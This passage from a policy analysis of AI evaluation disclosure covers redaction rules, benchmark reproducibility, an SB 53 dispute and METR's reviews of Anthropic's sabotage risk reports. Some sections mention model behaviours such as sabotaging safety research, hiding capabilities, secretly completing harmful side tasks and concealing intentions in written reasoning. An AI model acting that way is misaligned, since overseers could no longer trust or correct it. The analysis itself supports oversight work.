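| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 23 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 19 |

All three researchers had helped write STREAM. The companies had published their reports before it existed, so these scores don't show that they failed to follow a rule. Of the 23 criteria, 16 had each been partly or fully met by at least one company. Most of the missing detail was therefore of a kind that a competitor had already published, which makes it hard to argue that companies had to leave it out to protect secrets.

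Some of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people, so a reader could see that the model had improved but not that it had become about as good as an expert. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. The virology comparison favors the model because the experts had answered a harder version of the test. But the expert scores were already public, and Google could have included them in a line or two.

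OpenAI's choice of test format hid an improvement in o3. OpenAI gave o3 a multiple-choice virology test with one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor, o1. SecureBio, which wrote the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to find all the correct answers. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's advice to use the harder version, which came after OpenAI published its report. OpenAI disclosed that it had used the single-answer version, but not that the change might affect the result.

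Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. The report gave no sample question, so a reader couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure.

None of the three companies even partly met any of the other seven criteria, which include giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full, and stating what results would have changed the conclusion. The Astra system card, published more than a year later, does somewhat better on this last point because it gives OpenAI's 80% threshold for the biology test. But it leaves out the questions and the number of attempts.

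### Results that outsiders can't repeat

A much larger study suggests that missing test settings are normal across the field. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected 101,955 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They checked whether each record included the basic settings needed to rerun the test, such as the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. At least one setting was missing from 96.5% of records. For tests of agents, which work through tasks in many steps, every record lacked the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent.

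Developers documented their evaluations less completely than independent evaluators did. In 180 cases where both had reported a result for the same model on the same benchmark, the independent evaluators had recorded an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers had recorded none.

These figures describe a database of public results, which doesn't include everything the developers know. They may overstate what developers leave out, since a setting that a company reported in its system card could count as missing if nobody entered it in the database. The same caution applies to the finding that none of the benchmark records linked to a registered plan.

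Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score reported by only one party. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. The 5% threshold ignores chance variation, so some of these differences mean little. Overall, though, the differences suggest that readers shouldn't put much trust in a score that nobody else has reproduced.

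Developers were the only source for 0.8% of results on public safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% on agent benchmarks. Having other sources for public benchmarks doesn't help much with the tests that matter most to a regulator, because developers often keep their tests of weapons knowledge private, for good reasons, and outsiders can't run them.

### Whether disclosure is getting worse

The best-known measure of disclosure fell in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14 and Anthropic's by 5.

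Part of this fall comes from the way the index works. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers changed the indicators in 2025 and made several harder to meet. The 2024 scores had also risen largely because companies submitted reports containing information they had never published. In 2025 several companies, including Anthropic, didn't submit a report, so the researchers had to search for the information themselves.

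Many of the indicators don't concern safety tests, and a third cover matters such as training data and computing power. Wan and colleagues found that companies ran many tests on their main models but gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much of its test material had also been in the model's training data, so readers can't tell how far a high score reflects ability rather than memory.

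Companies that had signed the European Union's code scored slightly higher on the index than the rest, mainly because they published more about topics such as usage policies. This is weak evidence about the code's effect on evaluations, since signatories send their detailed test results to the AI Office and the index counts only public information.

The 2026 safety index also led to headlines about a decline, such as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The companies mainly retreated from promises to pause development, and a company can weaken such a promise while still publishing every test it runs.

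### Withheld results and missing tests

In some cases, a developer clearly has information that it hasn't published. Meta wrote that it had tested whether Llama 3.1 could help with weapons but gave no score. Anthropic reported which thresholds its low-refusal versions of Claude had crossed, so it knew their scores, but it didn't publish them. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power and energy it had used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. A reporting duty would be enough to get information like this to a regulator.

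In other cases, developers don't say whether they ran a test at all. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found no data from xAI on whether its models can speed up AI research, and no tests of manipulation from Meta. They also found no human uplift trials for any company's flagship model. These trials measure how much a model improves people's ability to do something dangerous. The companies may have run such tests and kept the results, but they may well not have run them, especially uplift trials, which are slow and expensive. If they didn't, a duty to report results would produce nothing, and the regulator would need the power to require a test, or at least an explanation for its absence.

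Companies rarely explain how they choose which risks to test. One reviewer complained that developers define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and don't discuss how they picked them. xAI, for example, left out AI research without explaining why, so outsiders can't judge whether the omission was reasonable.

None of the five reviews found a developer hiding a finished test with an alarming result. They had almost no chance of finding one, because they relied mostly on what companies had chosen to publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it had to assume official reports were truthful. There is strong evidence that public reports are incomplete, but much less evidence that companies hide bad results.

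### Why developers withhold details

Reed and colleagues guess at several reasons for the gaps they found, which are not based on statements from the companies. Elicitation details could help an attacker or a competitor. Sample questions could reveal hazardous information or leak into training data. Companies may also hesitate to state in advance what would change their conclusion, because they weigh many kinds of evidence together and the science is still changing.

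OpenAI withheld details of Astra's browser attack because the flaws might still be unpatched, which is a good reason. It is much harder to see how an attacker could use the number of attempts in a multiple-choice test.

The worry that the science is changing is fair, but companies could accommodate it. Reed and colleagues would let a developer register an indicative set of results that would suggest a higher risk, without promising to follow a rigid rule, then change its mind if it learned something new.

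Companies probably leave out some details because they gain little from publishing them. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored in the middle of the transparency index. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but see no benefit in a high one. The three highest scorers sell mainly to businesses, which presumably ask more questions before they buy. IBM's score of 95 shows that a large company can disclose a great deal, but IBM isn't competing to build the most powerful model, so it has fewer valuable secrets to protect.

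### The alleged breach over GPT-5.3-Codex

California's SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its own safety framework, and a dispute over whether it had done so began within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) classes the model as High for biology but not for AI self-improvement. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it was also the first OpenAI model to reach High for cybersecurity.

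The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework. The group said the framework requires extra safeguards to stop a model with High cyber capability from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group found no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the system card. It also said it had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, though it has no definitive test.

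The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that the framework didn't look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, so the allegation remained unproven.

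OpenAI's interpretation would be easier to accept if the company had put it in the framework beforehand, because a promise does little to constrain a company that can explain what it meant on the day it releases a model.

The Midas Project could bring its complaint within days because OpenAI had published both the framework and the rating, and the dispute doesn't show that OpenAI hid a bad result. But without the full results of the indirect tests, an outsider can't easily judge whether the model lacked long-range autonomy, and SB 53 requires only a summary. A duty to report full results would have helped California settle that question, but not the question of what the framework's wording meant. Incident reporting would have been irrelevant, since nobody had alleged that the model had done harm.

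### How long disclosure took in 2026

Disclosure can be late because a developer tests late, notices a problem late or reports it late. A reporting deadline fixes only the last of these delays.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". No other company disclosed how its outside tests related to internal use. OpenAI now requires alignment tests before internal use for models of Astra's class, but a reporting duty that began at public release would not make other companies do the same.

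OpenAI warned about Astra's cyber capability in August, within days of the tests, but released the detailed results only when it released the model, 27 days later. Under a duty to report evaluations, officials could have received those results in the meantime. Incident reporting would not have provided them, since the concern came from tests and not from any harm.

OpenAI corrected a mistake in the Astra system card 57 days after publishing it, lowering one of SecureBio's scores. A reporting deadline could have saved weeks if OpenAI knew about the error in September, but would have changed nothing if it noticed only in late October. A duty to correct results should therefore require developers to give the date they discovered the error.

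The July break-in at Hugging Face needed incident reporting, because a company under attack needs a warning within hours and a regulator may need to stop similar tests elsewhere. A duty to report evaluations would eventually have given a regulator the agents' score and perhaps a note on what had gone wrong. California's incident rules might not have required a report, since their narrow definition could exclude a break-in that injures nobody.

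## Can redaction protect secrets without emptying the report?

Some details that developers leave out of public reports would help a rival or an attacker. Redaction should remove only those details. But a developer could also remove a bad result and give the same reason.

The law recognises trade secrets and hazardous details as reasons for secrecy. A trade secret might be an unusual way of fine-tuning a model, and a hazardous detail might be a working jailbreak or a test question about making nerve agents. The law does not protect results that are merely embarrassing, such as a failed safeguard or a score above a risk threshold.

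A trade secret gets its value from what a competitor could do with it. A competitor can't build anything with the news that Astra scored above OpenAI's mark, so a company's fear of losing customers over that result doesn't make it a trade secret. Failed experiments are a harder case, because knowing what doesn't work saves a rival from repeating it, and American courts can treat that knowledge as a trade secret. A developer could therefore reasonably withhold the details of a training method that failed to remove a dangerous ability, but not the fact that the model still has the ability.

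Companies sometimes publish embarrassing results. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes one from Anthropic's August Risk Report. The filters meant to stop a model from helping to build biological weapons had not run on the contractor chats from May 2025 until April 2026. The disclosure revealed no method or hazardous detail, so neither ground for secrecy would have justified leaving it out. A redaction rule must require the same disclosure from a company that would rather withhold it.

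### What each law lets a developer remove

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act (bill) | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted grounds | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Much the same as California's | The same, plus "risk-prevention mechanisms" | For the public summary: sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards |
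| Reason the public gets | What kind of material and why, as far as the secret allows | Much the same as California's | What kind of material and why | No set reason for each removal |
| How long the developer keeps the original | Five years | Five years | At least five years | At least ten years, under the code |
| Who gets the original | The developer keeps it | The developer keeps it | The Under Secretary of Commerce | The AI Office |
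| Public-records law | Exempts incident, internal-use and employee reports | Protects commercial records if release would cause substantial competitive injury | Exempts verifiers' reports and supporting material | Allows refusal on commercial grounds unless the public interest in release is stronger |

California's SB 53 allows only redactions that are "necessary" for one of its listed purposes, but it doesn't assign anyone to check them. Officials would probably need an investigation or a lawsuit to see the unredacted text. The redaction clause applies to documents that a developer publishes, not to the confidential summaries of internal-use assessments, which the developer can keep vague anyway.

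Under the FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the Under Secretary would get the unredacted copy and could set standards for the reasons developers give for redactions. But the bill drops the word "necessary" for developers' own reports and doesn't define "risk-prevention mechanisms". A filter that blocks biology questions is surely one of these mechanisms. A developer could argue that the filter's failure rate is part of the mechanism, and so remove the post-mitigation results from the public report.

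The bill is stricter about reports by the licensed outside verifiers. Developers may redact these only as far as "reasonably necessary", and federal or participating state officials can ask for a review if they think a redaction is too broad. The Under Secretary may then read the original in private and must decide within 30 days. The bill has no equivalent procedure for a developer's own transparency report, where the test results would appear.

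It treats the annual compliance audit inconsistently. Under one clause, the Under Secretary receives an unredacted copy of every redacted publication, but under another receives only a redacted version of the audit report. The auditor can see everything, though the developer may forbid note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. A developer can also postpone a public report if it deploys a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons. It must send the report to the Under Secretary by the time of that deployment, and publish it once it deploys the model without those obligations.

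The European code requires a company to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the summary only has to describe the results of the risk assessment at a high level.

### When a regulator's copy can become public

A journalist or a competitor can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act. The act's Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential "commercial or financial information". For 45 years, when a company had been required to submit information, most courts let the agency withhold it only if its release would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make such information harder to collect in future.

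The Supreme Court dropped the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamps, and a grocers' association objected. The Court ruled, six to three, that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private. It didn't decide whether the promise is essential. Justice Breyer, dissenting in part, would still have required that release cause some genuine harm.

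An agency could probably withhold embarrassing results, such as failed safety tests, under Exemption 4 if the developer always keeps them private and the agency has promised confidentiality. Courts read "commercial" fairly broadly, so the results would probably qualify even if no competitor could use them. A 2016 law also lets agencies withhold a record only if they foresee harm to an interest the exemption protects, but courts disagree about how much that adds to Exemption 4.

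The FRONTIER Act's exemption covers the verifiers' reports and the material behind them, so a developer's unredacted transparency report might have to rely on FOIA's Exemption 4. The bill could prevent overuse of Exemption 4 by specifying which parts of a report the Under Secretary will publish. A developer that submitted a score under that rule couldn't claim that anyone had promised to keep it private. Congress would have to write the rule before the reports arrive, because the government might owe compensation if it published a trade secret after promising to protect it.

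### One report in three versions

In the earlier hypothetical case, the developer registered 12 tests but left out test 5, on fixing failed steps in chemical synthesis, after its model did too well. Suppose it had written up the test instead. The table uses invented figures to show what each reader would get.

| Line in the full record | Regulator | Outside reviewer | Public | Reason for any deletion |
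|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. We tested the release version with and without safeguards | Full | Full | Full | None |
| 2. Training took five times the computing power of our last model | Full | Full | "More than our last model" | Trade secret: rivals could estimate our costs and methods |
| 3. We asked 80 questions about making toxic chemicals (attached) | Full | Full | The number, the subject and one harmless sample | Hazard; later models could also train on the questions |
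| 4. We fine-tuned the model by our own method and allowed ten attempts | Full | Full | Everything except the method | Trade secret |
| 5. It scored 58% without safeguards and 4% with them; our danger mark was 50% | Full | Full | Full | None |
| 6. One jailbreak raised the 4% to 41% (wording attached) | Result only; can inspect the wording at our office | Result only; can try the wording on our machines | Result only | Hazard |
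| 7. We discarded an earlier run, which scored 31%, because the grader rejected correct answers | Full | Full | Full | None |
| 8. Safeguards were off for one named customer for six weeks | Full | Without the name | Without the name | Contract with the customer |
| 9. A named employee, one of five reviewers, opposed release | Full | Without the name | Without the name | Privacy |

The public version omits six details but keeps every score. Readers can still learn that the model crossed the danger threshold, that the safeguards hide this from ordinary users, and that one jailbreak undoes most of the safeguards' effect. These findings would be of little help to a chemist or a competitor.

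A less candid developer could call line 5 commercially sensitive, line 6 a risk-prevention mechanism and line 7 intellectual property. It would still publish six of the nine lines, but readers would learn that it had asked 80 questions and not how the model did. The amount of text removed is therefore a poor measure of whether a redaction is reasonable.

The good reasons for redaction also last for different lengths of time. The jailbreak loses most of its danger once the developer has fixed the flaw and retired the model. Rivals will probably have caught up with the training figures in a few years. But instructions for making toxic chemicals stay dangerous indefinitely, so no single expiry date would suit all redactions.

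### What METR found when it read the originals

Anthropic has already given an outside organization, METR, both the redacted and unredacted versions of a risk report and asked it to comment publicly on the redactions. In that report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe.

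METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found the redactions in Anthropic's report "justified on balance". METR considered their scope, whether it agreed with the stated reasons for them, whether they balanced Anthropic's interests fairly against the public's, and whether any redacted material bore on METR's own disagreements with the report. The redactions covered details of how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and where its internal research stood. Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, so readers knew that it hadn't cut anything elsewhere.

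METR recommended one change because readers of the public version couldn't follow its reasoning. Anthropic had redacted evidence METR relied on, which showed that Claude Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and that Opus 4.1 was not dramatically more capable than Opus 4. The final version disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) for Opus 4, along with some details about Opus 4.1. METR agreed that the estimate should stay secret. A developer could treat line 2 of the invented report the same way, keeping the number secret but naming the outsider who saw it. But METR couldn't verify the estimate, so its review gave readers less assurance than an independent calculation would have.

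METR's questions led Anthropic to find a mistake that unredacted text alone would not have shown. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

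METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, with five redactions. Anthropic labelled four of them as intellectual property and one as public safety. Although the company was cooperative and made only five redactions, it got two labels at least partly wrong. One of the four passages labelled as intellectual property contained none, though METR agreed that it was commercially sensitive. METR would have labelled the public safety one "public safety and operational security". It thought that publishing the five passages would do Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk, except that Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm to itself.

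METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out other information that it had shared with METR privately. Some of that information affected how readers should interpret the published results. For example, Anthropic told METR that its experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could secretly complete harmful side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than the report implied. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried about mistakes in the other experiments.

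### A report with no redactions

A report can also leave out important evidence without marking any redactions. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found no specific redactions to comment on in that section, but the argument depended heavily on evidence Anthropic had only summarised.

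The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, who judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic wrote that none of them believed the model met the threshold. It had followed up with the five whose original answers implied more risk. METR learned in private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic's published statement was inaccurate. METR expected Anthropic to correct it.

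The survey questions, which Anthropic also shared privately, revealed a bigger weakness. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50% chance", so someone who thought the chance was 45% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. METR judged the report's evidence inadequate, but agreed with the report's conclusion because of METR's own tests and the model's public record.

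METR published these details about the survey and Anthropic asked for no redactions, so the wording was evidently not much of a secret. Anthropic could have printed it in the first place, but a rule that governs only redactions would not have required that.

All three reviews took place under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could read them before publication. Anthropic changed nothing in the 2025 review. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how the model's training had changed. Anthropic had a general right to veto both 2026 reviews but did not use it. METR wanted to limit Anthropic's control to redactions in future, and the terms Anthropic accepted for METR's embedded team in October largely set that limit.

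The reviews appeared four to ten weeks after they began. Opus 4.6 was already in public use, and METR wrote that it would have been less confident without those weeks of public use. In the post accompanying the research review, METR (2026) recommends the version it wrote before Anthropic's expected corrections. Keeping both versions public lets readers see what the company's own text left out.

### When Anthropic must call in a reviewer

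Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk. The company addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate documents. Under the policy, Anthropic promises to disclose every redaction in a Risk Report and aims to give a brief reason for each. The listed grounds are legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy, but the list is open-ended. Intellectual property includes "confidential business information", a term that is probably broad enough to cover some embarrassing results.

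Under this policy, an outside reviewer gets the whole report except passages that Anthropic can't legally share or must withhold to preserve its legal rights. The reviewer judges the redactions by the same four criteria that METR used and can criticise Anthropic publicly without revealing confidential information. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company.

But Anthropic has to arrange a review only if the report both covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or would roughly double the pace of AI progress. A report is significantly redacted if someone who read only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic could therefore redact a report on a less capable model as heavily as it liked without triggering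 a review.

The decision about what counts as significant also stays with people who already have the unredacted report: the chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a group of trustees that elects some of the directors). At least 200 employees receive that report too and could object, which is a useful check, but they work for the company whose redactions they would be criticising.

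The Trust can also request a review whether or not the report meets those conditions, and Anthropic (2026) lists this power among its April 29 changes. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) notes that the Trust had not requested one for the August Risk Report and wants it to do so at least next time. The August report would have been a good occasion because it raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misaligned models and disclosed an unreleased model. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the Risk Reports as valuable for transparency but notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting".

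### Chemicals, cars and medicines

Other industries have tried several ways to stop companies from claiming too much secrecy. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let chemical companies mark information they submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) as confidential. Companies often didn't have to explain a claim when they made it, and claims did not expire. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that nearly all notices for new chemicals contained a confidentiality claim. The EPA challenged very few of these claims, but companies withdrew nearly all the claims it did challenge. The agency presumably picked weak claims to challenge, so the rest may have been stronger, but many would probably have failed too.

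The 1976 act denied confidentiality to health and safety studies, but companies got around this by claiming the chemical's name as a secret. The public could then read that a substance had harmed laboratory animals without learning which substance it was. An AI developer could do much the same by publishing a score without saying which version of the model it had tested.

Congress rewrote the confidentiality rules in 2016. A company now has to justify most confidentiality claims when it makes them, and the EPA must review most claims that hide a chemical's identity and at least a quarter of the others. Most claims lapse after ten years unless the company justifies them again. When the EPA asked companies to renew old claims for chemicals still in use, no company defended several hundred of them, and the EPA moved to publish those chemicals' names. The first claims made under the new law reached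 the ten-year limit in June 2026, so nobody can yet tell how well the limit works.

Crash reports can lose their most informative part when companies are allowed to redact them. Under a 2021 order, carmakers and operators must report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which publishes the data. They can ask the agency to keep three things confidential: the version of the system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Waymo generally let the agency publish its accounts, but through 2025 Tesla routinely withheld its own, leaving readers with only a stock notice that the text might contain confidential business information.

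The agency still had the full accounts, so it could investigate. The order didn't let companies hide when and where a crash happened or whether anyone was hurt, so the public could see those facts about Tesla's crashes. But it usually couldn't see what the driving system had done. Waymo's practice makes it hard to believe that every such account contains a valuable secret. The stock phrase also shows that a written reason achieves little if a company can use the same one every time.

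The European Medicines Agency has the best record of the three. In 2016 it began publishing the clinical reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a medicine. Its policy is that clinical data are generally not commercially confidential. A company proposes redactions and justifies each one, and agency staff who have the full report decide which to accept before publication. In the first year they rejected most of the redactions proposed on commercial grounds, and very few of the published pages had any. In 2020, in two related cases about releasing reports on request, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the agency didn't have to presume such reports confidential.

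This checking takes a lot of staff. The agency suspended most publication at the end of 2018, when it was moving from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit, and resumed in stages only in 2023. An AI regulator would have much less to read, since clinical reports can run to thousands of pages. But the medicines agency has more leverage, because a company can't sell the medicine across the EU without approval. An AI regulator without that power would need penalties for companies that redact too much.

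### Which limits worked

The best-supported safeguard is review by someone who has read the unredacted original. Such review sharply cut redactions in medicines, exposed weak claims in chemicals, and caught inaccurate labels at Anthropic. The reviewer also needs the power to overrule the company. METR could only recommend changes, which was enough with a cooperative developer.

Written reasons for redactions help when a reviewer will test them or the company has to give them again later. The several hundred chemical names that nobody defended are good evidence for this, and the best evidence so far for expiry dates on redactions. An AI law could protect training details for a few years, protect jailbreaks until the developer fixes them, and let a regulator renew the protection for weapons information.

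Listing the facts that companies may never withhold takes less work than reviewing every redaction. This approach kept the basic facts of Tesla's crashes public, but it failed for chemicals when companies could hide the one fact that made a study useful. For an AI test, the list should therefore include the version tested, whether safeguards were on, the number of attempts, the score, the pass mark and any discarded runs. These facts seem unlikely to help someone build a weapon or copy a model.

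Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act has such a list or an expiry date, although the Under Secretary could add some standards by rule. The list would also have to include what a report must contain. Otherwise a developer could leave the same facts out of its first draft, as Anthropic did with its survey questions, and have nothing to redact.

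## Does a duty to report discourage testing?

A developer could also skip a test instead of redacting its result. Suppose OpenAI suspects that a new model could help someone make a chemical weapon. If it tests the model and confirms this, a full reporting duty would require it to tell a regulator, who might delay the release. Without the test, it would have nothing to report. A duty could therefore leave everyone, including the developer, knowing less about dangerous models.

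Since the early 1980s, economists have studied whether a duty to report discourages testing, mostly among sellers of ordinary goods. The best practical evidence comes from American chemical companies, which have had to report bad findings for almost 50 years.

### When buyers treat silence as bad news

One answer is that a duty is unnecessary, because buyers assume the worst about companies that stay silent. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) considered a seller who knows the product's quality and can stay silent but can't lie. His example is a box that holds up to 100 apples. If the seller labels it "at least six", buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. Even a monopolist therefore does best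 by printing the true number.

Economists call this process unravelling. The sellers with the best goods disclose their quality first. Buyers then think less of everyone who is still silent, so the next best sellers disclose too, until only the worst, who have nothing to gain by disclosing, stay silent. Paul Milgrom published a similar argument in the same year.

Grossman's argument holds only if disclosure costs almost nothing and buyers can check it afterwards. Buyers must also care about the number of apples and know that the seller has counted them. If AI met these conditions, California's ban on false statements would be enough. Customers would assume the worst about any model without published biology results, so developers would publish the results to reassure them.

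AI developers meet few of these conditions. Outsiders can't check a score from a version of the model they can't use. A company that buys a coding assistant will probably pay the same price whether or not the model could help a stranger make nerve gas, since the victims would be other people. Outsiders also often don't know whether the developer ran a test.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, show why this last condition matters. If some firms never test, a firm with a bad result can stay silent, and buyers cannot tell it from an untested firm. Suppose a product's expected harm is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and half of all firms have tested. Buyers will then expect a harm of about 59 from a silent firm, because the silent firms are the untested ones, which average 50, and the tested ones that found more than 59, which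 average 79. A firm that has found a harm of 90 is therefore much better off staying silent.

### How a duty changes the incentive to look

In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, each firm decides whether to pay to learn its product's risk. A duty to disclose makes this knowledge less valuable to the firm, because it can no longer publish good news and hide bad news. The duty also makes silence less damaging, because buyers assume that a silent firm hasn't tested and that its product is about average, whereas without the duty they suspect that it is hiding something. Fewer firms therefore test, and if the effect is strong enough, the duty defeats itself because firms have little to disclose.

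Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. A duty to disclose reveals bad results, while voluntary disclosure leads more firms to test and so reveals more good results. The case for a duty is stronger for dangerous AI models, since a regulator mostly needs the bad results. But in Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms can't make a product safer after learning its risk. An AI developer can add safeguards, so even a test that nobody else hears about may prevent harm, and that benefit is lost if a duty discourages the test.

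An earlier analysis, Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), was more favorable to disclosure duties. Shavell found that sellers who may stay silent spend too much on acquiring information, and that requiring them to disclose it is desirable. He thought buyers might need more freedom to withhold what they know. An oil company, for instance, might not survey a field if it had to tell the farmer about the oil before buying the land.

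This result seems to support a reporting duty for AI developers, who are sellers, but it assumes that the seller starts out knowing no more than the buyer, as Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) point out in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*. In their counterexample, a homeowner suspects there is water under her house. Under a duty to disclose, she may decide not to hire a surveyor, because buyers will then take her for an ordinary owner who had no reason to look. Meanwhile, some owners of sound houses pay for surveys that serve only to set them apart.

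A developer whose staff have used a model for months is in much the same position as this homeowner, because it may have a good idea of which tests would go badly. If a duty to report does deter testing, the developer could well skip the tests most likely to find a problem.

Bar-Gill and Porat also note that voluntary disclosure breaks down if a buyer may ask, "Did you investigate and get bad news?" and the seller must answer truthfully. The European Commission can ask AI companies that question and fine them for a misleading answer. Any deterrent to testing may therefore already exist in Europe, even for results the code of practice doesn't cover.

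One proposed compromise would let the seller stay silent until the sale but require disclosure afterwards. This preserves more of the incentive to investigate than an immediate duty to disclose does. It would suit AI badly, though, because the regulator would get the report only after release.

Economists have found the same tension in medicine. Dahm, González and Porteiro Fresco (2008), in *Trials, tricks and transparency*, modelled drug companies that choose whether to run a trial and whether to report it. A compulsory register of trials, combined with a voluntary database of results, reveals everything because, by Grossman's argument, doctors who know that a trial took place can treat a missing result as a bad one. But companies then gain less from trials and run fewer of them. In principle, Dahm and colleagues prefer the voluntary database without the register, but they give the register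 qualified support where doctors can't correctly predict whether a company will run a trial. That exception probably applies to AI, because outsiders are poor at predicting which tests a developer will run.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a test costs the developer 1 and has a 30% chance of finding a problem. Finding the problem early is worth 10 to the developer, perhaps because it avoids a recall. Disclosing it costs 8, through delay, bad publicity and legal trouble.

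| Rule | Expected gain, before the cost of the test | Does the developer test? | Does the regulator learn of a problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | Yes | No |
| Duty to report | 0.3 × (10 − 8) = 0.6 | No | No |
| Duty to report, and a visible failure to test costs 1 | 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 | Yes | Yes |

The regulator learns nothing under either of the first two rules, but the second is worse because the developer doesn't know about the problem and so can't fix it.

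The result depends heavily on the cost of disclosure. If that cost falls from 8 to 6, the expected gain under the duty is 1.2, and the developer tests without further pressure. The developer breaks even at a cost of about 6.7. If the cost is above 10, every discovery is a net loss, and the developer becomes less willing to test the more it suspects there is something to find.

The example also leaves out the benefit of a clean result, which might let the developer release its model with fewer restrictions. If that benefit is worth 1, it adds 0.7 to the expected gain, and the developer tests even under the duty alone.

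A bigger problem is that developers can choose how thoroughly to test. Suppose a weaker version of the test, with little elicitation, costs 0.3 and has a 10% chance of finding the problem. Without a duty, the developer prefers the thorough test, because its net gain is 2 rather than 0.7. With a duty and a charge of 1 for a visible failure to test, the weak test yields 0.9 and the thorough one 0.6. The developer will therefore run the weak test and usually report a reassuring result. For AI, this seems more likely than a developer running no tests at all.

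### Forty-nine years of substantial-risk reports

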